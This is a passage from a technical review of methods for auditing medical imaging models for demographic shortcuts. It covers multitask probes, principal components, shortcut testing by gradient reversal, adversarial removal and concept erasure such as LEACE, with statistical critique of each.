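A further problem is that using race could hardly have changed the model's AUROC. Black patients supply 6.0% of the CheXpert scans with effusion and 8.2% of those without. Scoring every scan only by the effusion rate in the patient's racial group would give an AUROC of 0.51. Adding such a weak predictor to an image model that already reaches 0.87 would make almost no difference. We therefore cannot tell from the unchanged AUROC whether the model adjusted every score for race or ignored race.

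### Whether a gain from joint training measures relatedness

The comparison also assumes that two tasks help each other if and only if they are related. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, tested this on about four million images of building interiors. Their tasks included finding edges, estimating depth and the direction each surface faces, and segmentation (labelling every pixel with the type of object it belongs to). They trained a network on each pair of tasks and compared it with half-size networks trained on one task each, so that the total computation was the same.

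The effect of a pairing depended heavily on the set-up. The table shows how adding segmentation changed performance on edge detection.

| Network | Training images | Change in edge detection |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.9 million | −35% |
| Large | 3.9 million | +28% |
| Large | 200,000 | −22% |

The two tasks were the same in all three rows, so the change cannot reflect a fixed relationship between them. Across all the pairs, the gains in the small network were almost uncorrelated with those in the large one (r = 0.08). Adding surface direction as a task improved the other task in 15 of 16 networks, but predictions of surface direction tended to get worse.

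Standley and colleagues also compared these gains with earlier measurements of transfer, or how well features trained for one task serve another, which is close to what a frozen probe measures. They found no correlation (r = −0.12 in the small network), although the estimate is rough because it rests on only ten pairs. A high probe score and a gain from joint training may therefore be evidence of different things. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, concludes from the same result that the outcome of joint training depends on much more than the nature of the tasks. *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (2023) still treats defining task relatedness as part of the problem.

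Sharing a network can also hurt performance. In the small-network experiments, joint training on two tasks gave a total loss 7.6% worse on average than training two separate networks, each as large as the shared one. An unchanged disease AUROC could therefore reflect a small gain from the race labels offset by a small loss from sharing the backbone. A shuffled-label model like Caruana's would help separate the two effects, but Glocker and colleagues did not train one.

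A protected attribute can also improve predictions without being a shortcut. In *Multi-Task Learning for Mental Health using Social Media Text*, Benton, Mitchell and Hovy (2017) trained a network to predict suicide attempts and mental health conditions from the posts of 9,611 Twitter users. They added a head that predicted gender, using labels for 1,101 of the users. Adding this head seemed to improve several predictions, including those of suicide attempts and anxiety, at a fixed false positive rate of 10%, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

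Gender became harder to predict under joint training. Benton and colleagues doubt that the small number of gender labels explains this, because joint training helped other tasks with few labels. They suggest that gender helps to distinguish mental health conditions, but not vice versa. They had matched users without a condition to users with one by gender, so gender alone should have done little to separate the two groups. If the gain is real, it may have come from features of language that both tasks need.

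### Error rates moved although AUROC did not

In Glocker and colleagues' multitask models, the error rates of some groups shifted although the AUROC hardly changed. The table gives the false positive rates for "no finding" on CheXpert, including the preprint's rates for a second network design, ResNet-34.

| Network | Women, disease only | Women, joint | Men, disease only | Men, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
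| DenseNet-121 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

With DenseNet-121, the joint model wrongly classified three more of every 100 sick women as healthy than the single-task model did, and two fewer of every 100 sick men. The AUROC within each sex changed by at most 0.01.

The change for race on MIMIC-CXR was larger. With joint training, the share of effusions the model missed rose from 21% to 26% in Black patients and fell from 16% to 14% in White patients. This widened the gap from 5 to 12 percentage points, but the AUROC stayed at 0.91 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients, so it would not have revealed the difference on its own.

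These shifts do not yet show that the disease output uses sex or race. With ResNet-34, the shift between the sexes went the other way, which would be odd if joint training had revealed a real link between sex and disease. Chance could explain this. Glocker and colleagues trained the main disease models with three seeds, and the results on CheXpert had a standard deviation of about 0.006. A change of 0.03 is several times larger, but they report no standard deviation for the multitask models. Training both models with several seeds and comparing their error rates as well as AUROC would settle whether the shift has a consistent direction.

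### Inspecting the features by principal components

Glocker and colleagues also examined the representations directly, using principal component analysis. The first component is the direction in which the features vary most across the scans, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Each scan has a score on each component. The researchers plotted the scores on the first four components for 1,000 scans from each racial group and looked for differences between groups.

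In the disease-only model, the first component separated scans by disease, and the plots showed no obvious pattern for sex or race. Younger patients clustered with the "no finding" scans, as expected. In the multitask model, sex dominated the first component, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. Since the components are at right angles, Glocker and colleagues took this as a sign that the disease, sex and race outputs are largely unrelated and that each head combines the shared features differently.

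But principal components are at right angles by construction, in any dataset. The finding would be informative only if the disease head used the second component alone, and nothing in the method prevents the head from using the others too.

The statistical tests in the same study suggest that it does. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each group's scores that lies below each value, and measures the largest difference between the two groups. The table gives the p-values for comparing women and men, adjusted for the number of tests.

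| Scores | Disease-only model | Multitask model |
|---|---|---|
| Component that best separates disease | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| "No finding" output | 0.18 | 0.00085 |
| "Pleural effusion" output | 0.24 | 0.034 |

In the multitask model, both disease outputs differed detectably between the sexes, but the disease component did not. If the outputs depended only on that component, they should differ no more than it does. They probably also depend on components that carry information about sex. The difference in the "no finding" output is consistent with the shift in the model's error rates.

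Even in the disease-only model, some outputs differed by race. Black patients' effusion scores differed from those of both other groups, as did Asian patients' "no finding" scores. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge these associations but say they found no strong evidence that the disease models use race. They also warn that plots can miss weak correlations.

A non-significant test can also miss a difference between the groups. With 1,000 scans in each group, the curves must be about 1.36 × √(2/1,000) = 0.061 apart to reach significance at the 5% level, even before any adjustment for multiple tests. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, that gap corresponds to a shift of 0.15 standard deviations. If one group's false positive rate is 0.20, the other's could then be as high as 0.245 without the test reliably detecting the difference.

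### Projecting the disease head onto the components

There is a direct way to find out which components the disease head depends on. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the directions of the components, each of length 1, then

w·h = (w·v₁)(v₁·h) + (w·v₂)(v₂·h) + … + (w·v₁₀₂₄)(v₁₀₂₄·h).

The number w·vⱼ is the head's weight on component j, and vⱼ·h is the scan's score on it. The difference between women and men in the average product of these two numbers is the component's contribution to the sex difference in the disease output, before that output is converted to a probability. The table gives invented values for three components and assumes the others contribute nothing.

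| Component | Standard deviation of scores | Head's weight | Mean score, women minus men | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

The second component accounts for about 96% of the variance in the disease output but only an eighth of the difference between the sexes. Half of the difference comes from the first component, although its weight in the head is very small. Most of the rest comes from the fortieth component, which researchers would not normally plot.

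Glocker and colleagues published their trained models, so others could do this calculation for every disease output. It works best when done separately for patients with and without the disease, since otherwise a real difference in how common the disease is would also affect the result. Even then, the calculation shows only an association, because component 40 could measure a sign of disease that is more common in women. Only changing the features can test whether the output depends on sex itself.

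### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

Inspecting the first few components assumes that the features that vary most are the ones that matter most to the network. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this assumption with networks whose correct outputs they knew. In one experiment, a small network received 32 binary digits and had two outputs. The easy output repeated one of the digits, and the hard one gave 1 if the sum of four other digits was odd and 0 if it was even. The network learned both outputs perfectly, and the two features mattered equally because each determined one output.

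In the last layer before the outputs, the easy feature nevertheless accounted for far more of the variance. A plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters, defined entirely by the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got the easy output right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance. Someone who relied on the plot would have concluded that the network computed only the easy feature.

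Lampinen and colleagues found that features accounted for more of the variance in a network's representation when they were learned earlier or were more common in the training data. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between it and the easier one but did not close it. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up, attributes this partly to a network's ability to represent a complex feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions.

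In chest X-rays, sex is easy to recognise and divides the patients almost evenly, so it could dominate the first component of a multitask model whether or not the disease output depends on it. Only 7% of the CheXpert scans come from Black patients, which may partly explain why race appeared in later components. A faint visual sign could appear in a much later component even if the disease output relies on it.

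The size and even the direction of these effects vary with the network. In tests on images of single objects, colour, the easiest feature, accounted for the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape, the hardest, accounted for the most in networks with ResNet-style skip connections. The differences were weaker when each output had only two possible values, as the disease outputs do. Variance may therefore be less misleading in an X-ray model than in the small network, but an auditor cannot know this in advance. Glocker and colleagues also used t-SNE, a plotting method that places similar scans close together, but it does not reliably solve the problem. t-SNE showed the hard feature somewhat better when there was one easy feature but obscured it when there were several.

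### The comparison with a foundation model

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) applied the same inspection to a foundation model from Google researchers. The model had been trained on everyday photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India, to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones. Outsiders could send images to the model and receive its features but could not see or change its weights. Glocker and colleagues compared it with the DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert in the earlier study.

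The researchers tested whether the first three components differed between women and men and between each pair of racial groups, with 12 tests for each model. Ten were significant for the foundation model and four for the DenseNet-121. Those components explained 37% of the variance in the foundation model's features and more than 53% in the DenseNet's. They concluded that the foundation model captures more information that may be unrelated to disease and encodes sex and race more strongly.

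They then trained three disease classifiers on the frozen foundation features, one linear and two with hidden layers, and scored them by true positive rate minus false positive rate on resampled test data. All three did worse than the DenseNet-121. Compared with their average across groups, their scores were 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women on "no finding" and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on effusion. By the same measure, the gaps for the DenseNet-121 in the earlier study work out at about 3% and 5%, so the foundation model roughly doubled them.

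Glocker and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to the biases in the features. The gaps and biases occur together, but the models differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause. The DenseNet-121's whole backbone was trained on CheXpert's patients and labels, whereas the foundation model's backbone was trained mostly on Indian X-rays and then kept frozen. A less accurate model may also have larger gaps for reasons unrelated to encoding. The researchers themselves say that freezing may explain part of the difference.

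Training the same classifiers on a frozen ImageNet backbone would show how large the gaps become when a backbone has not adapted to the patients. Erasing sex and race from the foundation features and retraining the classifiers would test the explanation more directly. When Kim and colleagues later removed the linear traces of sex and race from other foundation models, disease detection barely got worse.

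## Changing the strength of attribute encoding and watching the errors

Brown and colleagues train many copies of one model on the same data, changing only how strongly an attribute head influences the backbone. If the errors become more unequal as the encoding gets stronger, they conclude that the model uses the attribute as a shortcut. They call the method shortcut testing, or ShorT.

### The procedure

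1. Attach an attribute head to the disease model, with the layer that multiplies its gradient by λ in between. Train the model with 25 values of λ from −0.1 to 0.1 and five seeds for each, which gives 125 models.
2. Discard the attribute head, freeze each backbone and train a new linear probe to measure how well it encodes the attribute.
3. Measure each model's AUROC for the disease and the inequality of its errors on the same test patients.
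4. Drop the models that detect the disease too poorly. For effusion, the minimum AUROC was 0.8.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation, ρ, between encoding and unfairness across the remaining models.

The Spearman correlation compares two quantities using the ranks of their values. It is 1 if they always rise together, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and near 0 if there is no consistent tendency.

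The main experiments used the chest X-ray collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 65,394 training images and age as the attribute. Varying λ moved the probe's average age error across almost its whole possible range. At the largest positive λ, the error came close to the 6.4 years of a network trained only on age, and at the largest negative λ, it approached the 13.6 years from always guessing the average age.

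### A fairness measure for age

Separation is a fairness criterion that requires error rates to be the same across values of the attribute among patients with the same true diagnosis. Brown and colleagues chose it because age may truly affect the risk of disease, in which case a good model should flag a larger share of older patients. That model would be unfair under a criterion that required equal flagging rates at every age.

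To measure separation without cutting age into bands, they fit two logistic regressions to the model's yes-or-no decisions, one for patients with the disease and one for patients without it:

log-odds of a flag = c + β × age.

Among patients with the disease, β describes how the true positive rate changes with age. Among the others, it describes the false positive rate. The separation value s is the average size of the two slopes, ignoring their signs:

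s = (|β₁| + |β₀|) / 2.

A value of 0 means that neither error rate rises or falls steadily with age. An age difference of Δa years corresponds to a change by a factor of e^(sΔa). For s = 0.02 and ten years, this is e^0.2 ≈ 1.22, which Brown and colleagues describe as a 22% change in performance per decade. For s = 0.01, the change per decade is about 10.5%.

A logistic slope gives a change in the odds. If both slopes are 0.02 and the false positive rate is 0.20 at age 30, the odds are 0.25. Ten years later the odds are 22% higher, at 0.305, and the rate is 0.23. At age 70 the rate is 0.36. A true positive rate of 0.80 would rise only to 0.83 in the first ten years, because the same proportional change in odds moves a high rate less. A small s can therefore mean a large difference between a young and an old patient, but "22%" overstates the change in most of the rates a clinic would look at.

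The measure also assumes that errors change in one direction with age. If a model did worst on the youngest and the oldest patients, the slopes could be close to zero. As a check, Brown and colleagues repeated the effusion test using the largest gap between four age bands and two other fairness measures, and got similar results.

### Effusion under three versions of the training data

To see whether the test responds to the correlation between age and effusion, Brown and colleagues made two altered versions of the NIH dataset by leaving out films. For the biased version, they mostly dropped older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. For the balanced version, they dropped films until the ages of patients with and without effusion matched. The AUROC and separation in the table are for models trained without an age head.

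| | Original | Biased | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age with effusion | 51.3 | 55.8 | 50.1 |
| Mean age without effusion | 48.2 | 44.6 | 50.0 |
| AUROC for effusion | 0.882 | 0.901 | 0.883 |
| Separation | 0.011 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| ρ between age error and separation | −0.224 | −0.668 | 0.116 |
| p-value of ρ | 0.016 | below 0.001 | 0.22 |

A larger age error means weaker encoding, so a negative ρ means that models with less age information had more equal errors. The relationship was weak on the original data, strong on the biased data and not significant on the balanced data. ρ differed significantly between the original data and each altered version.

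The biased data raised the AUROC only because age had become a better predictor. The same models performed worse when Brown and colleagues tested them on the original and balanced versions. Reversing the age gradient roughly halved the biased models' separation and slightly lowered the AUROC. Balancing the training data worked better for effusion, because it brought separation close to zero and left the AUROC unchanged.

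The other two chest X-ray labels, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and "abnormal" (any finding at all), showed the same pattern as effusion on the biased data but not on the original data. There, atelectasis showed no relationship, and "abnormal" showed a significant one in the opposite direction, with fairer errors in models that encoded age more strongly. Brown and colleagues suggest that these models used age too little. This is possible because, as in the breast-tissue example, a model may need the attribute to correct for a difference in how a disease looks. Of the three labels, only effusion gave evidence of a shortcut on the original data, and its p-value would remain just below 0.05 after a correction for three tests (0.0156 × 3 = 0.047).

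### Race and an enlarged heart

The researchers also tested whether models use race as a shortcut for predicting cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in CheXpert. The label is more common in Black patients (19.8%) than in White patients (11.5%), so race could help a model predict it. Because race has only two values in this test, they measured encoding by the probe's AUROC and unfairness by equalized odds, which compares true and false positive rates between the groups.

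Across 123 models, the AUROC for predicting race correlated positively with how unequal the errors were (ρ = 0.469, p < 0.001). The correlation for effusion was negative because encoding of age was measured by prediction error, which falls as encoding improves, whereas AUROC rises. In both experiments, models that encoded the attribute more strongly had more unequal errors.

For race, greater fairness did not seem to require lower accuracy. Some models in the sweep were fairer than the ordinary model and detected cardiomegaly equally well. If one of these replaced the original, the audit would have helped reduce the unfairness as well as detect it.

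### Unequal errors in acne without a clear shortcut

The dermatology experiment used 12,027 training cases from clinics that diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, a far larger age gap than for effusion, and the network encoded age strongly. Its errors were also very unequal. The five ordinary models had separation values from 0.058 to 0.076 and were much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. Yet ρ was −0.177 and not significant (p = 0.075), despite all the usual warning signs of a shortcut.

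Brown and colleagues give the inequality for acne as up to 53% per decade, and they report 47% for effusion models trained on biased data. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 53% is a fall, 1 − e^(−0.755), and the 47% is a rise, e^0.384 − 1. Calculated as a rise, the acne figure would be 113%. The separation for acne is about twice the separation for effusion.

They conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main cause and suggest other causes. Acne may look different in older people, the dataset may contain too few older patients with acne, or the quality of the labels or photographs may vary with age. Collecting more photographs of older patients with acne might then help more than hiding age from the network.

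However, a non-significant result does not show that the shortcut is absent. The acne correlation of −0.177 is statistically indistinguishable from the −0.224 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in effusion, because with slightly over 100 models in each sweep, the standard error of the difference is about 0.13. The acne models were also tested on only 1,925 patients, compared with 17,723 films for effusion. A smaller test set makes the fairness measure noisier, which pulls the correlation towards zero. If noise made up half the variance in separation between models, a true correlation of −0.25 would appear as about −0.25 × √0.5 = −0.18.

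### Similar encoding, very different errors

The study's most informative comparison is between effusion models trained on balanced data and those trained on biased data. Brown and colleagues selected the models whose probes predicted age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years.

| Training data | Models | Average separation | Range | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 24 | 0.0016 | 0.0003–0.0035 | 1.6% |
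| Biased | 43 | 0.0384 | 0.0335–0.0461 | 47% |

The probe scores were similar, but the average separation was 24 times as large in the biased models as in the balanced ones, and the two ranges were far apart. Someone with only the probe scores would have judged the two sets of models equally risky. The separation differed because of the training data. Giving weight to age helped the disease head where age predicted effusion, but helped little in the balanced data.

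Brown and colleagues resampled the test films as well as the training films, dropping films by age and diagnosis alone. This should hardly affect separation, which describes how error rates change with age among patients with the same diagnosis, so it probably explains little of the difference. The researchers also tested the ordinary models on all three versions of the test set, and those trained on balanced data were still considerably fairer.

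### What the correlation leaves open

The test applies to a training set-up, not to one finished model. A hospital will use a single network, trained at λ = 0 with one seed. The sweep compares other networks trained on the same data with more or less pressure to encode the attribute. If the correlation came mainly from models trained with strong gradient reversal, it would be weak evidence about the effect of small changes around λ = 0. Plotting all the models, as Brown and colleagues do, at least lets a reader see which ones produce the trend.

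Nor does ρ measure the size of an effect. Consider two invented sweeps of five models each.

| Age error (years) | Separation, sweep A | Separation, sweep B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0112 | 0.050 |
| 9 | 0.0111 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.0110 | 0.035 |
| 11 | 0.0109 | 0.015 |
| 12 | 0.0108 | 0.020 |

Sweep A has a ρ of −1 and sweep B only −0.8, although hiding age makes almost no difference to patients in sweep A and separation falls by 60% in sweep B. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects whether a shortcut is present but does not quantify its strength or impact. An auditor can fill part of this gap by also reporting how much separation changes between the strongest and weakest encoding.

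Reversal can also make a model fairer by reducing its accuracy. A model that flagged patients at random would have the same error rates at every age and a separation of zero. On the original effusion data, weaker age encoding was associated with slightly fairer errors but also lower accuracy, so some of the gain in fairness could have come from the loss of accuracy. The minimum AUROC of 0.8, which the researchers describe as arbitrary, removes only the worst models.

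A partial correlation would separate the two explanations better. It estimates the relationship between encoding and unfairness among models of equal accuracy:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)).

Let x be the age error, y the separation and z the AUROC, and suppose that r(xz) is −0.5 and r(yz) is 0.4. With the observed r(xy) of −0.224, the partial correlation between x and y, controlling for z, is (−0.224 + 0.2) / √(0.75 × 0.84) = −0.03, and the evidence of a shortcut would disappear. The values for r(xz) and r(yz) are invented, but Brown and colleagues released the data behind their plots, so others can compute the real ones.

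Their own answer is that a shortcut must affect fairness by more than the change in performance explains, and they advise choosing a fairness measure that isn't determined mainly by overall performance. The argument is convincing for the biased data, where separation halved while accuracy dropped only slightly, and for cardiomegaly, where there was no visible trade-off. The balanced data are inconclusive because separation was already so low that reversal could hardly reduce it.

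Gradient scaling also changes more than the attribute. A backbone trained to hide age may discard features such as a curved spine or calcium in the aorta, some of which could also help to interpret the lungs. The disease head then adapts to the remaining features. Retraining the whole network therefore does not isolate the attribute, which a strict test of use would do. A change in the errors shows that they depend on something that λ altered, which could be the attribute or a feature that overlaps with it.

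#### How many independent observations there are

The p-values treat each model as an independent observation. But all the chest X-ray models start from the same pretrained weights and are trained on the same films, and the exponential spacing of λ puts many of them close to the ordinary model. If the 125 models carry less information than 125 independent ones would, the p-values are too small.

Brown and colleagues checked the test's false alarm rate in a simulation. They added a small coloured square at a random position to images of handwritten digits, and the network classified each digit as below 5 or not. When colour and label were weakly correlated, the test detected a shortcut in 3 of 50 datasets, close to the expected 5%. When the correlation was strong, with a red square on roughly 90–98% of one class and 15–23% of the other, it detected the shortcut in all 50. Because they controlled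 the images, they could also switch a square's colour directly, which confirmed that the network hardly relied on colour unless the correlation was high.

The simulation supports the method, but its networks were small, with three layers of ten units each. A cautious auditor could average the five seeds at each λ before computing ρ. That would leave 25 points, so ρ would need a magnitude of about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlations for the biased effusion data and for cardiomegaly are large enough. The correlation of −0.224 is too weak, unless averaging out the noise between seeds strengthened it.

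Training more models also cannot make up for a lack of patients. Every model in a sweep is tested on the same patients, so a few unusual ones could create a trend that appears across all 125 models. The cardiomegaly test set had 3,818 patients. If about 9% of them were Black, as in the training films from Black and White patients, and 20% of those Black patients had the cardiomegaly label, the label applied to only about 66 Black patients. With a true positive rate of 0.80, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 66), or about 5 percentage points.

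Brown and colleagues warn that small subgroups can make the test misleading. They used a single measurement per model because the errors varied less with the choice of test patients than between models, and they suggest that future versions account for this uncertainty. One way would be to repeatedly resample the test patients at random, recompute every model's separation and ρ each time, and report the spread.

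### Why reversal needs a fresh probe

The test depends on knowing how much attribute information each model encodes. The attribute head used in training is not a reliable measure of this, because under gradient reversal it can fail to predict the attribute even when the model still encodes the information.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this with tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. In one experiment, the network predicted whether a tweet had originally contained a positive or a negative emoji, while a reversed head tried to predict the author's race, which had been inferred from dialect and location. The data were balanced, so chance was 50% for both tasks. After 50 passes through the data, the reversed head was right 49.0% of the time, and race seemed to be gone. The researchers then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design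 on the same tweets. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets the network had never seen.

They found the same result in all four combinations of task and attribute they tested. The table gives the accuracy of the fresh classifier; the reversed heads all had an accuracy of about 50%.

| Main task | Attribute | Without reversal (%) | With reversal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the emoji | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
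| Whether the tweet addresses another user | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Whether the tweet addresses another user | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Whether the tweet addresses another user | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Reversal removed some information about race but very little about gender and age. Accuracy on the main task fell by 2 to 3 points in three of the four cases.

Elazar and Goldberg found the gap surprising, since the two classifiers had the same design and data. It probably arises because the reversed head has to follow a representation that keeps changing. Suppose one feature is 1 for one group and −1 for the other. Once the head has learned this, the backbone can swap the two values, and the head is wrong about almost everyone until it relearns them. If the swaps continue, its accuracy averages about 50%, although the feature always separates the groups perfectly. A fresh probe is trained on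 a fixed backbone, so it can learn which value each group has.

Stronger reversal did not reliably reduce encoding. For race and sentiment, raising the strength, λ, from 1 to 3 increased the fresh classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 60.2%, and at 5 the network failed to learn the main task. Using five reversed heads lowered the accuracy to 54.8%, the best result for this pair, but with ten the network again failed to learn the main task. Widening the head helped for gender and age but not for race. λ is therefore a poor measure of encoding. Plotting errors against it could put models in the wrong order, so shortcut testing correlates the errors with a probe's score instead.

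Brown and colleagues used an age head with two hidden layers during training, but their fresh probe had none, so it could have missed non-linear traces of age. They report that adding one or two hidden layers to the probe made no material difference.

A fresh probe can also overstate what a network encodes. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), working with Elazar, repeated the gender and age experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. On tweets by authors who were not in the training data, the fresh classifiers still did better than chance after reversal, scoring 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On blogs, reviews and other collections of tweets, most results were close to 50%, even for networks trained without reversal, because the classifiers had mostly learned patterns peculiar to one sample.

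Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, and they say their results do not contradict the finding that reversal can fail to remove an attribute. Probes on reversed X-ray models therefore need the same checks as any other probe, on new patients and at a second hospital.

### Changing the training data instead

Auditors can also leave out the attribute head and vary how strongly the attribute predicts the disease in the training data. The biased and balanced effusion datasets and the skewed heart failure experiments by Jabbour and colleagues both take this approach. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* extends it to the whole range of correlations between device and disease. As the training correlation grew, performance became more uneven, and the biased classifier tended to label patients scanned on one of the devices as ill.

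Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, apply this approach to hospital signatures in cancer images. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so a network can learn to recognise where a slide came from. Their networks distinguished two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The researchers trained each network twice and tested it both times on slides from one target hospital:

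- *Full exclusion.* The training set contains both cancers from the other hospitals and nothing from the target hospital.
- *Partial exclusion.* The training set also contains one of the two cancers from the target hospital.

If the network learns only what the cancers look like, adding slides of one cancer should not make it much worse at recognising the other. In the worked example, adding squamous slides from the target hospital increased errors on adenocarcinoma from 48 to 198 of 256, or from 19% to 77%. Errors on squamous carcinoma fell from 149 to 2 of 257. A plausible explanation is that the network had learned to treat the hospital's signature as a sign of squamous carcinoma.

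Kheiri and colleagues summarise this as a "deceptive signal", the change in the error rate for the excluded cancer minus the change for the included one. Here it is 0.58 − (−0.573) = 1.153, on a scale from −2 to 2. Across three network designs and several combinations of hospitals, nearly all the signals were positive, with averages from 0.28 to 0.86.

Single values need some care to interpret. For the same network and hospital as in the worked example, the signal averaged 0.13 over five seeds when the researchers left out adenocarcinoma and 1.01 when they left out squamous carcinoma. The largest reported average, 1.15 for another network, does not match the 0.37 calculated from the average error rates listed beside it.

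A network that sees a hospital's squamous slides should get better at recognising them, and this harmless improvement alone raises the score. The rise in errors on the excluded cancer is better evidence, but it could have another cause. The two cancers are equally common in the full exclusion set, so adding slides of only one makes that cancer more common overall, and a network may then predict it more often for slides from every hospital. To rule this out, researchers could add the same number of squamous slides from a different hospital and see whether the errors rise as much.

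Even with that control, partial exclusion creates a correlation that the original data may not contain. It shows that a network is susceptible to learning a hospital's signature when that signature predicts the cancer. Shortcut testing examines the correlation already present in the data, and its result for effusion was much weaker for the original dataset than for the biased one. The tests also require different amounts of training. Kheiri and colleagues need two training conditions for each excluded class, with several seeds each, while a full shortcut-testing sweep takes 125 models.

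A balanced dataset can also be an unreliable reference point. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) defines the conditions under which balancing produces a fair model. In many cases balancing fails to remove the unwanted dependence, and it can interfere with other remedies. The chest X-ray results contain a mild example. Matching ages lowered separation from 0.011 to 0.002 for effusion but only from 0.010 to 0.008 for "abnormal", so most of the inequality for "abnormal" had some other source.

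Balancing and reversal may work best together. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several remedies on three datasets, including CheXpert with effusion as the main task and sex as the possible shortcut. The remedies included gradient reversal, splitting the representation into one part for the disease and one for the attribute, and penalising statistical dependence between the two parts. The models' reliance on the shortcut varied with the strength of the correlation in the training data. The best models combined rebalanced data with one of the methods that act on the representation, and needed a similar amount of computation. Differences in the representations did not always appear in the classification scores, which is another reason to measure encoding separately.

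### Later uses of shortcut testing

Other researchers have cited the method more often than they have repeated it, and none appears to have independently replicated the full sweep. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes the procedure and repeats that users must choose the fairness measure carefully and check that gradient scaling consistently changes the encoding. Kheiri and colleagues mention the method as an example of work that measures bias through outcomes. Achara and colleagues point out that it works on features and cannot show where in an image a shortcut lies, which their own comparison of three models is meant to do.

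*Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development*, the heart-ultrasound study, comes closest to a second sweep. Its researchers varied the weight of the adversarial heads and compared AUROC by sex and race for four heart conditions, including a narrowed aortic valve and a weak left ventricle. AUROC can miss differences in error rates between groups.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* also relates encoding to fairness gaps, but it compares models built separately for different tasks, which differ in much more than their encoding. A replication of shortcut testing would need to cover the full range of λ on data from a new hospital, with enough patients in the smallest group to measure that group's errors well.

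## Removing the attribute from a trained model's features

Erasure can test the network that a hospital will use, which shortcut testing cannot. Auditors leave the backbone unchanged, edit the representation h so that the attribute can no longer be read from it, and measure how much the disease output changes.

### Removing one direction

Let u be a direction of length 1 in the space of features. The number u·h measures how far a patient's features extend along u, so subtracting that amount removes it:

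h′ = h − (u·h)u.

After this edit, u·h′ is zero for every patient. Choosing u is difficult. Suppose s measures the fluid-like shadow on a film, z is 1 for women and −1 for men, and s is unrelated to sex. The network has two features, h₁ = s + z and h₂ = s. Its main head uses only h₁, so it scores women two units higher than men with the same shadow. Two choices of u seem natural.

- *The weights of a sex probe.* A probe can recover sex exactly from h₁ − h₂ = z, so its weights point along (1, −1). Removing that direction changes the features to (s + z/2, s + z/2). Women still score one unit higher, and a new probe can still partly predict sex.
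- *The difference between the group averages.* Women and men differ on average only in h₁, so this direction is (1, 0). Removing it leaves (0, s). Sex is gone, but so is the only feature the main head uses.

### Repeated projection

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection in 2020 to remove the information that remains after one removal. They train a linear probe, remove its direction, train another probe on what is left, and continue until the probes do no better than guessing. In the example, the second probe's weights point along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0), so the features no longer contain information about either sex or fluid.

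A real representation has hundreds of dimensions, so two rounds would not delete them all, but each round deletes more. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used the method to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. After twenty rounds had deleted 360 dimensions, a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method deleted 17 dimensions and left no information about parts of speech that a linear classifier could use.

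### LEACE and its guarantee

LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. For an attribute with two values, it needs the average features m, their covariance matrix Σ, and a list c with the covariance between each feature and the attribute. The edited features are

r(h) = h − t(h)c, where t(h) = cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

The number t(h) is a linear estimate of the attribute from the features, and c is the direction in which the group averages differ. LEACE therefore estimates the attribute along one direction and subtracts that estimate along another. In the example, c = (1, 0) and t(h) = h₁ − h₂ = z, so the edited features are (s, s). The table compares the methods for a woman with s = 2.

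| Edit | Her features | Original head's score, any patient | Best score from a new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | s + z | s |
| Probe direction, one round | (2.5, 2.5) | s + z/2 | s + z/2 |
| Probe directions, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in averages | (0, 2) | 0 | s |
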